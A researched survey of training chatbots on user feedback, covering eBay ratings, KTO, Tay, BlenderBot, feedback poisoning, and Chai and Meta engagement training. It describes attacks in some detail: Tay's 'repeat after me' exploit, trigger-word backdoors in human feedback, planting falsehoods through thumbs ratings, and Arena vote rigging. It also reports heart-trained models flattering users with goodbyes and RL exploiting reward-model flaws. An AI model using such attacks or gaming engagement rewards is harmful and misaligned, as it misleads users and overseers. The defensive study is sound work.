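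Imitating the logged translations worked much better, but the ratings contributed almost nothing. Imitating only five-star translations scored 34.4, a random selection of the same size scored 34.2, and using every logged translation scored 34.5. The starting model had never seen product titles, and the log contained many examples from eBay's own translation system.

Searches provided a more useful signal. If a user searched for *candado bicicleta* (bicycle lock) and clicked on a product, the researchers could check whether its translated title matched the query. A title with *candado* scored higher than one with *cerradura*, another word for lock. Training on the logged translations without this signal raised the match with users' queries from 46.0 to 63.2, and adding the signal raised it to 68.1. BLEU barely changed, from 34.4 to 34.5. The researchers had to combine the signal with imitation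 because the model would otherwise have learned to write only the query words.

This doesn't prove that implicit signals are better than explicit ones. A star rating applies to one translation, but a query can be used to score any translation of the title, including new ones the model wrote during training. eBay also showed everyone its single best translation instead of choosing at random, so there were no useful propensities for correcting the star ratings.

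### KTO: training on thumbs without pairs

Imitating liked answers makes no use of the thumbs-downs. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular training method from 2023, does learn from bad answers, but it needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Thumbs rarely come in such pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which only needs answers labeled good or bad. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

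$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

- *r*<sub>θ</sub> measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began.
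- *z*<sub>0</sub> is the reference point, an estimate of the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model. KTO computes it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.
- β controls how quickly the value *v* levels off.
- λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> are the weights of desirable and undesirable answers, and λ<sub>y</sub> is whichever of the two applies.

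With β = 0.1 and both weights at 1, a liked answer whose *r*<sub>θ</sub> equals *z*<sub>0</sub> has a loss of 0.5. If *r*<sub>θ</sub> exceeds *z*<sub>0</sub> by 20, the loss is 0.12, and further increases barely lower it. Making answers more probable indiscriminately doesn't lower the loss much, because *z*<sub>0</sub> rises too.

KTO's loss is also nearly flat for liked answers to which the model assigns extremely low probability, so these answers have little effect on training. This helps when someone clicked the wrong icon, but it can also exclude difficult examples that would improve the model.

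The two weights let KTO handle unequal numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend setting them so that the total weight of the thumbs-ups is 1 to 1.5 times that of the thumbs-downs. With nine thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down, each thumbs-down should therefore count six to nine times as much as a thumbs-up.

In one test, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, compared with 40.0% for DPO. When the training data had only one answer per prompt, which is closer to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the KTO model still solved 50.0%. In another test, KTO outperformed DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers. But the researchers made their training data by splitting preference pairs into good and bad answers, and did not test KTO on thumbs ratings from a live product.

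KTO does not correct for which answers the old model showed. It also treats every answer with a thumbs-up as good, so it would count the friendly goodbyes that earned thumbs-ups in Meta's data as good answers. Researchers have since used KTO for other purposes, including training reasoning models to be more factual in *MR-Align* (2025) and experiments with simulated users.

### What is practical in 2026

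Weights are still useful for evaluating a few discrete choices instead of whole answers. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a chatbot that coached students using their health data. They evaluated two decisions per turn: which of three tools to use, if any, and whether to answer concisely or in detail. With only eight combinations, at most 0.29% of the weights reached their cap of 50. Always using a tool had the best estimated result overall, but it appeared to make people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities much less satisfied. The study had only seven users and 280 ratings, so it demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about health coaching.

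Logs can also mislead when users choose the model themselves. In an example from *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026), readers who like concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate it more favorably than other people would. The paper proves that a small experiment that randomly assigns models, plus reruns of each model on stored prompts, is enough to estimate how well each model would do across all users. The experiment shows how users rate different answers, and the reruns supply the answers to score. The large log only makes the estimates more precise. The proof assumes that users influence an answer only through the recorded prompt, and it covers single exchanges, not long conversations.

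Xiang and colleagues evaluate whole answers by using similarity in meaning instead of probabilities. Their method gives old, human-rated answers more weight if they resemble the new model's answers, and uses them to correct the ratings of AI judges. They tested it on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In one set of tests, its estimates of how often people preferred GPT-4's answers were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for doubly robust estimation and 41 for inverse propensity weighting. But they had to approximate the weights with a classifier because they lacked the models' token probabilities. When they measured similarity with word counts, doubly robust estimation did slightly better than their method in one of four comparisons and tied with it in another.

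Agents are harder to evaluate because each action changes what happens next. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes simulating how a new agent would behave. This avoids importance weights, but the result depends on how good the simulation is.

A chatbot company can therefore use weights to choose between system prompts, tools or models, as long as it randomizes the choice and records the probabilities. For whole answers, it is usually better to have the new model write its own, score them with a reward model, and check the scores against human judgments or an A/B test. When training, companies can use recent data so that the logged answers come from nearly the same model as the one being trained. Meta got better results from recent prompts than from older ones, and Cursor can retrain its coding agent every five hours.

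## Chatbots taught by the public, and users who sabotage the teaching: from Tay in 2016 to today

eBay's star ratings misled the researchers by accident, because shoppers were probably rating something other than the translation. Other users mislead on purpose. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and shut down about 16 hours later.

### What Tay repeated and what it learned

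Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. The company called it an experiment in "conversational understanding" and promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Tay drew new material from the text of users' messages, not from ratings. Within a day it was praising Hitler and attacking feminists.

On 25 March, Microsoft vice president Peter Lee apologized in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made a critical oversight that let a group of users exploit a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. Lee didn't say what the vulnerability was, but CNN (2016) identified it as the command "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever the user typed next.

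The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that many of the nastiest of Tay's 96,000 tweets were sentences users had told it to repeat. These are not evidence that users changed Tay, because a chatbot can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything. Other tweets were not copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". It also called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", and in the same 15 hours tweeted "i love feminism now".

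Accounts differ on where the unprompted tweets came from. A case study by the security organization MITRE, reposted by PromptRiskDB, states that attackers used the command to fill Tay's data with racist language, which Tay later repeated to innocent users. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a personal blog that reconstructed the day from posts on the message board 4chan, argues that ordinary trolling had not poisoned Tay in the first few hours, before someone found the command around 4:50 p.m. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (2016) objected to the word "learning", which Microsoft had used in its first statement to reporters.

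Microsoft released few technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether the Gervais tweet came from users' messages that day or from the public data Microsoft had used to build Tay. The case is good evidence that hostile users will find a public chatbot within hours, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a company trains a model on feedback.

### A chatbot that asked what it should have said

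Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), at Stanford and Facebook, tried a more controlled way of learning from conversations. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, they built a "self-feeding chatbot" that turned its own conversations into training examples. It made small talk by choosing from 127,712 stored replies.

After each user message, a classifier estimated the user's satisfaction from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, the user's message became an example of a good response at that point, and the conversation continued. This works for small talk because both sides play the same role. It wouldn't work for an assistant, because imitating users would teach it to give instructions rather than follow them.

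If the estimate was lower, the chatbot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" In a sample of 200 answers, 53% were replies that the chatbot could have used word for word. The rest were suggestions ("you could say..."), instructions or lists of options. The model learned to predict the unedited answers as a separate task, which also helped it choose better replies.

The researchers started with up to 131,438 examples from conversations between two people. They added 60,000 messages from apparently satisfied users and 60,000 answers to the chatbot's question. The test was to pick the real next message from 20 candidates:

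- With 20,000 of the original examples, the new data raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%.
- With all 131,438, it raised accuracy from 44.7% to 46.3%.

On average, 20,000 answers to the question helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users, probably because each answer addressed a mistake. Training the chatbot on its own replies made it worse. Even when Hancock and colleagues kept only replies that had apparently satisfied the user, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 40.4%.

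Trained on only 1,000 rated examples, the satisfaction classifier caught 84% of the dissatisfied users, and 84% of the users it flagged were dissatisfied. The obvious alternative was to ask for help whenever the model was unsure of its next reply. At its best setting, that method caught 99% of the mistakes, but only 39% of the replies it flagged were mistakes. A model can be unsure because several replies would be fine, as when someone asks whether it likes seafood.

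The "users" were paid workers whom the researchers had told to chat naturally. Some misunderstood the task or gave poor answers, but none had a reason to sabotage the chatbot.

### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

In August 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, tested BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and remember facts about the user. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could choose a reason, such as off topic, nonsensical or rude.

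Meta planned to retrain the model in large batches, so a hostile user could not change its weights during a conversation. A safety classifier also checked messages from both the user and the chatbot, and the chatbot changed the subject if either looked unsafe.

In early tests, users rated few of the large model's messages, liking 4% and disliking 3%. Meta asked three annotators to judge a sample of rated messages from a smaller version of the model. They agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. Meta counted a message as disliked if even one of the three disliked it, which made likes harder to confirm than dislikes.

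An experiment with paid workers suggested that users could give more useful feedback than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The previous model, BlenderBot 2, gave good answers 33.2% of the time. Training it on good-or-bad ratings raised this to at most 37.8%. Training it on feedback about which step had failed (the search query, the use of the search results or the final reply) raised it to 42.0%, and combining the two kinds of feedback raised it to 47.0%.

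### Telling helpers from trolls

Meta expected some of BlenderBot's users to be hostile. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, compared ways to recognize bad feedback automatically. They built a benchmark called SafetyMix, in which simulated users each label about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Half the users are helpers, who label correctly, and half are trolls, who mislabel in various ways. The researchers then train a classifier on 200 of these labels and measure its errors on a clean test set.

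To find suspicious labels, the researchers divided the training data into parts. They trained a model on all parts but one, had it predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeated this for every part. A simple filter removes each label that disagrees with the prediction. A stricter one also removes everything from users who disagree with the predictions too often. A third method calculates a score for each message *x*:

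$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar f_{\text{user}}(x)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability the model assigns to the label the user gave, *f̄*<sub>user</sub> is the average of this probability over the user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives a label a 60% chance of being right. The score is 0.75 if the user's other labels average 90%, but only 0.4 if they average 20%, in which case the filter may remove the label.

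Filtering by user and by label worked best overall:

| Who labels the data | Error with no filter | Removing suspicious labels | Removing suspicious users and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Half are trolls who flip 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| The same, with messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 11% |
| Half are trolls who mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% |
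| Half are trolls who mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Half are trolls who often label at random | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Half are trolls who send only subtly toxic messages and mark them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

Even a perfect filter would leave an 8% error rate in the second row, because removing the trolls' data leaves less to train on.

The last row, which covers the users the benchmark calls "gaslight trolls", is the most important for later attacks. Most of the filters made the results worse there. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because nobody else labeled messages of this kind correctly. The filter learns what is normal from the same data it is supposed to check, and the trolls supplied most of the data on this subject.

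The researchers also tried the scoring method on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot conversations. It found poor messages more accurately than a filter that judged each message separately, because people who sent one toxic message were likely to send more.

### BlenderBot 3x: what the ratings were worth

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used the collected data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Meta released over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. The experiments used the 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months.

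About 26% of those conversations were "adversarial", meaning that the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. Annotators rated 75% of people's messages as good in ordinary conversations but only 46% in adversarial ones. For the chatbot's messages, the figures were 86% and 77%. Publicity probably contributed to the hostility. A small advertising campaign before launch had attracted much less hostility, whereas after launch many users wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta's chief executive.

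People who wrote hostile messages did not necessarily give false ratings. In adversarial conversations, annotators approved of 81% of the messages users had liked, compared with 77% of those users hadn't rated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. Thumbs-downs were often unreliable, as annotators approved of 46% of the messages users had reported as inappropriate and 53% of those reported as nonsensical.

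Xu and colleagues then trained several reward models to predict whether annotators would call a message good:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 user ratings | 80.7% |
| User ratings after removing unreliable users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 annotator judgments | 88.8% |
| Annotator judgments and filtered user ratings | 89.2% |

Removing unreliable users improved results by only 1.3 points, while a quarter as many paid judgments outperformed the user ratings by 8.1 points. Most of the errors in the user ratings may therefore have come from carelessness or honest disagreement, which a troll filter isn't designed to catch.

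Xu and colleagues trained the chatbot to imitate messages labeled good and applied a method called Cringe loss to those labeled bad. For each token in a bad message, Cringe loss makes a likely alternative more probable relative to that token. Training a small version directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings brought no significant gain. They got better results by first training a reward model, then using it to label every message in the log, including the great majority that nobody had rated.

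The full-size model went through three rounds of this training. The researchers discarded good examples from users who had also sent unsafe messages. After finding errors that the reward model had missed, they added rules against repeated phrases and missing punctuation. Annotators rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses as good, up from 85.3%. In 957 live conversations, users liked 3.47% of messages, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. This is good evidence that deployment data can improve a chatbot even when many users are hostile. But the reward model also learned from annotators' judgments and existing safety data, so the gain doesn't show what user feedback could do by itself.

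Training the original small model on the reward model's labels improved its ratings but not its safety. In the most hostile conversations, its share of safe responses fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues raised the share to 99.6% with examples of when to change the subject and when not to.

### Deliberate attacks on feedback

The trolls in Meta's data mostly wanted to provoke the chatbot. A more serious attacker would try to change how it answers other people. Researchers have studied several such attacks, which differ in how much the attacker controls.

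In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied an attacker who controls part of the annotation. A malicious annotator writes prompts containing a secret word and marks the harmful answer as the better one. This is meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, so that anyone who adds the word to a request gets a harmful answer. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at recognizing harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot required poisoning about 5% of the data. An outsider would struggle to supply that share of a company's paid comparisons, though a dishonest contractor might manage it. The researchers trained their own models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and did not attack a company's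 product.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can get false answers into a chatbot's training data even though ordinary users can't write those answers themselves, a restriction many people have seen as a protection. The attacker writes a prompt that leads the model to produce a falsehood some of the time, then gives those answers a thumbs-up and the accurate ones a thumbs-down. If the company trains on this feedback, the model may repeat the falsehood to people who ask a normal question about the subject.

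Hillel and colleagues used this method to plant facts about imaginary animals, false financial news and insecure coding habits. The attacks worked with both KTO, which trains on good-or-bad ratings, and DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. The researchers also measured how much a model could absorb if the attacker had direct access to the training data, which no ordinary user has. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open ones. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

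Those figures are an upper limit on what an attacker could do through ratings. The researchers simulated the logs, mixed them with a public dataset standing in for honest users, and trained two models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-5 also produced planted text when prompted, but they did not train it. A real company's ordinary data cleaning may remove much of such an attack. Meta, for example, drops near-duplicate prompts before training, and this attack works by repeating similar prompts.

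Rigged votes can distort the choice between models without changing any weights. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min and colleagues studied an attacker who can only vote, but can often tell which model wrote an answer. With more than 190 models on the site, a given model appears in only about 1% of new comparisons, so voting only when it appears is slow. But the site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also move that model up or down the ranking. By voting in every comparison, the attacker could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes, added to about 1.7 million others. The researchers tested this on historical votes, not on the live site.

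A few hundred votes can change a model's rank because neighboring models often have nearly equal scores. They can also change which of two similar chatbot versions a company chooses, if it bases the choice on ratings. But in an A/B test, the company decides which version each user sees, so an attacker needs many accounts to be sure of reaching both.

### What defenses can do

Rate limits are the simplest defense. If an attack needs 200 ratings and the company counts at most five from each account, the attacker needs 40 accounts instead of one. Those accounts are much harder to get if each requires a payment or a phone number rather than just an email address.

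Reputation systems give more weight to users whose past ratings agreed with reliable judgments, which makes new accounts less useful to attackers. The user-based filters for BlenderBot are a version of this. They rely on trolls usually misbehaving repeatedly, but a patient attacker can rate honestly for weeks and lie about one subject. Filtering can also remove honest users' feedback. Against ordinary trolls, only 54% of the examples that the best filter in SafetyMix removed were troll examples. A model trained on other users' ratings may be unable to distinguish a troll from a doctor who gives a thumbs-down to a popular medical myth. Even before filtering, honest ratings are unrepresentative of users as a whole.

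Robust aggregation combines ratings so that a few extreme ones cannot shift the result much. A company could count each account once per topic, or use a median instead of an average. If 100 people rate a model from one to five and ten attackers all give it a one, the median usually moves little. This suits leaderboards and comparisons between finished models, but it is less useful for answers in private chats, which get one rating at most. For those, the company would have to group similar answers and require approval from several unrelated accounts. If the subject is obscure, the group may contain no honest ratings, which is the gaslight-troll problem again. The imaginary animals in Hillel and colleagues' experiments are an extreme case, since only an attacker would ask about them.

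Outlier checks look for unusual patterns, such as a burst of nearly identical prompts or a group of accounts that always vote alike. They work best against crude campaigns like the one against Tay. An attacker who varies the wording and spreads the ratings over several weeks is harder to tell from a group of people who share an interest.

The company can also delay training on new feedback. This gives engineers time to inspect the data and to train two versions of the model, one with the new batch and one without. Comparing their answers can reveal a planted claim if the test questions cover its subject. General benchmarks are unlikely to help, because even the direct attack in *LLM Hypnosis* lowered the knowledge score by only 0.3 points. A separate set of annotator judgments is more useful, as long as it never includes user feedback.

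### Why adding clean data may not help

Hillel and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. If so, a larger company is not automatically safer, although companies have often assumed that millions of honest ratings will outweigh a few malicious ones.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers with a trigger in the prompt, and the hidden behavior was answering in German. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added clean lists without the trigger to the poisoned ones, the backdoor appeared, and it grew stronger as they added more clean lists.

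The paper explains this with a simple regression model, which is easy to follow with made-up numbers. Suppose a model predicts how strongly to show the hidden behavior as

$$3\,w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}}$$

The first term counts only if the prompt asks for a list of numbers, and the second only if it contains the trigger. The task has a factor of 3 because it is more prominent in the prompt. The poisoned examples contain both, and many combinations of weights would give the right prediction of 1. Training usually produces small weights, and the combination with the smallest sum of squares is 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger. If someone adds the trigger to an ordinary question, the prediction is only 0.1.

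Clean lists contain the task without the trigger, and the correct prediction for them is 0. The task weight therefore has to fall to 0, and the trigger weight has to rise to 1 to fit the poisoned lists. The clean examples make the model rely on the trigger instead of the task, so the same trigger in an ordinary question now produces a prediction of 1.

The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Adding unrelated instructions weakened it but did not eliminate it. In a training set of fixed size, the backdoor was strongest when an intermediate share of the examples was poisoned, so enough dilution can still weaken it. In these experiments the model was fine-tuned to imitate examples, and it is uncertain how far the result applies to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

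A backdoor can complicate the practice of holding data back for testing. If engineers train a test model on a suspicious batch alone, they may find nothing wrong, so they also need to train one on the batch mixed with the clean data the real model will see. Even then, they may miss the backdoor unless one of their test questions contains the trigger.

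## Chatbots trained for engagement, from 2023: Chai and Meta

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained its chatbots for engagement, meaning how often, how long and how regularly people use a product.

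### Chai: longer chats and returning users

Chai started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. It then trained a much smaller reward model on labels taken from its users' behavior:

- Continuation: a reply was good if the user sent at least *K* more messages. *K* = 2 worked best.
- Retry: a reply was good unless the user asked for another version of it.
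- Stars: Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars.

For each user message *x*, the chatbot drafts *n* replies, and the app shows the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \underset{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; r_\phi(x, y), \qquad n = 4$$

This best-of-*n* selection doesn't change the chatbot's weights, which limits how far a flawed reward model can distort its behavior. If the chatbot would write a certain reply once in 1,000 tries, best-of-4 can raise that to at most 4 in 1,000. Drafting 16 replies instead of four made conversations another 13.6% longer, but took four times as much computation. Chai also found that adding a one-second delay made conversations 3% shorter.

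With 12 million training examples, the continuation label lengthened the average conversation by 51% and the retry label by 21%. Predicting which replies would get four stars had no clear effect, probably because 84% of ratings were already four stars. These averages exclude conversations of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones would have dominated the result. Half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but one in 1,000 had more than 5,000. The excluded conversations include the longest ones, where dependence on a chatbot would be the greatest concern.

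Chai also ran a 30-day test on new users, comparing three reward models with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retry label barely lengthened conversations, but it improved retention (the share of users who come back) about twice as much as the continuation label did. Bing's engineers had found a similar split between searches per visit and visits per user. The reason may be that a cliffhanger or an annoying reply can provoke another message, whereas asking for a new version is a fairly clear complaint. Irvine and colleagues don't test this explanation. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points, so the combined label's lead over the retry label may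 be due to chance. The figures are also relative, and Chai didn't publish the underlying rates, so a 30% gain could mean going from 3% of users to 3.9%, or from 20% to 26%. The paper is unfinished in places, with an "X%" where a result should be.

In *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), Chai applied the same selection method to three different models and to a blend of them, and again compared them on 30-day retention and engagement.

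### Meta's "love" reactions

Meta went further and trained the chatbot itself to attract positive reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this work on Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Users can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, or "love" reaction, and about one answer in 1,000 gets one.

Meta chose hearts because they were associated with retention. New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the chatbot's answers on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher. This is only a correlation, and people who give more hearts may also be people who like chatting with an AI.

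The researchers trained a classifier on a million answers, a tenth of which had received hearts, to predict whether an answer would get one. Across ten earlier models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in Meta's A/B tests. Meta hadn't trained any of those models to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show that the score stays accurate once a model is trained to raise it. The classifier was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals.

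Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by reward models trained on annotators' judgments. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
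| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The 9.7% increase has a confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%, which is too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although the same person may have sent many of them.

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the higher weight on hearts kept saying "Bye!" to a user who was typing gibberish. Even the model with the lower weight answered one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their answers didn't get longer, but they became more cheerful and used more exclamation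 marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Chai's continuation label, which rewards replies that keep people typing, would have penalized the goodbyes that the heart signal favored. Han and colleagues did not report whether users in the test came back more or less often. They suggested rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the rewards together, but left this for future work.

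### How Meta trained its AI characters

Meta's longest published record is the one by Nie and colleagues on its AI characters. Meta tested seven of the 15 versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and the following spring. Each version went through the same cycle:

1. Meta gathers recent conversations from the public and from internal testers, and filters them.
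2. Annotators read a conversation with two possible answers and choose the more engaging one. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers.
3. Engineers train reward models on these choices. One scores single answers and guides the training. Another reads both answers side by side and serves as a check.
4. Models write several answers to recent user prompts, and the best become examples to imitate. Some come from a model with 405 billion parameters, which Meta used only for this purpose, so the released 70-billion-parameter model can learn from a larger one.
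5. The new model imitates these examples, gets a small round of preference training to fix urgent safety and style problems, and then goes through reinforcement learning.
6. Candidates that do well in offline tests go into a seven-day A/B test.

Users' reactions influence training less directly here than in the work on hearts. The main reward is a prediction of what annotators find engaging, and users' behavior then shows whether the new version worked. The latest reward model agreed with annotators on only 75% of pairs from stored conversations, and on 65% of pairs from conversations the annotators were having themselves.

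### Breadth, depth and eight releases

Meta judged each version by two metrics. For a test group of *n* users over seven days,

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i}{7}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\#\{i : S_i > 0\}}$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of days on which user *i* was active and *S<sub>i</sub>* is the number of messages the user sent. Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the characters. Depth is the average number of messages among people who sent at least one.

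Suppose a group has four people. One sends 140 messages spread over all seven days, another sends 10 on a single day, and two never write. Breadth is 29% and depth is 75. If a better model leads one of the silent users to send three messages on one day, breadth rises to 32% but depth falls to 51, although nobody wrote less. Depth can therefore mislead when a new version changes who uses the product, so Meta was right to report both measures.

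The table shows the change in each metric compared with the model then in use, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns show how often the reward model rated the new version's answer higher than the previous version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on user traffic | Preferred on internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (−1.7 to 1.0) | +3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
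| 9 | +1.7% (0.7 to 2.8) | +1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% (0.9 to 3.3) | +3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (3.5 to 5.5) | +18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (1.6 to 2.7) | +19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | +11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
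| 15 | +0.4% (−0.1 to 0.9) | +5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight releases improved both breadth and depth. Their figures show seven increases in each metric, but only six versions improved on both, four of them with statistically significant gains on both. That is still a strong record for live tests, and the gains in versions 11, 13 and 14 are too large to be chance.

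Pictures, as well as better conversation, raised engagement. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, about as much as the version's whole gain. Version 10 could send pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of its engagement.

The model also became better at staying in character. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. However, other skills declined. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for Meta's standard model of the same size.

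### Version 12

The reward model scored version 12 as Meta's biggest improvement yet on user traffic, but users disagreed, and engagement depth fell. On conversations from internal testers, the reward model scored version 12 above the old version only 43.7% of the time.

Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot toward answers unlike those the reward model had learned to judge. The reward model scored such answers unreliably, and training favored those it scored too high. In response, Meta now wants a new version to win about 60% of the reward model's comparisons with its predecessor, and treats 65% or more as a warning.

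The ceiling is based on one failed release, version 12, and the other releases support it only weakly. Version 11 had already exceeded it, at 66.5%, and was a clear success. Version 14, which came after the ceiling was set, reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth of any release. The side-by-side reward model did put version 14 under the ceiling, at 64.0%, and version 12 over it, at 66.8%. The disagreement between the two kinds of traffic looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other release.

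### Why thumbs and continuation were poor rewards

The scores from Meta's predictors of thumbs-ups and continued conversations correlated well with those of the annotator-based reward model. They also tended to rise from version 7 to version 12, a trend that included the version that failed. Nie and colleagues found four biases in the predictors that reinforcement learning could exploit. The predictors scored long answers above clarifying questions, gave high scores to flattering goodbyes like those in the experiment with hearts, and could do well by recognizing the kind of chat. They also relied too heavily on the mood of the earlier conversation, because a user who is already happy is more likely to react well to the next answer, whatever its quality. Meta therefore used the two predictions only to help choose answers for the imitation data, not as rewards.

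A chatbot can also pick up habits that the reward doesn't encourage. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model so that using them couldn't raise the reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the chatbot copying the style of the conversation so far, which includes answers from earlier chatbots. They now clean the prompts as well as the reward.

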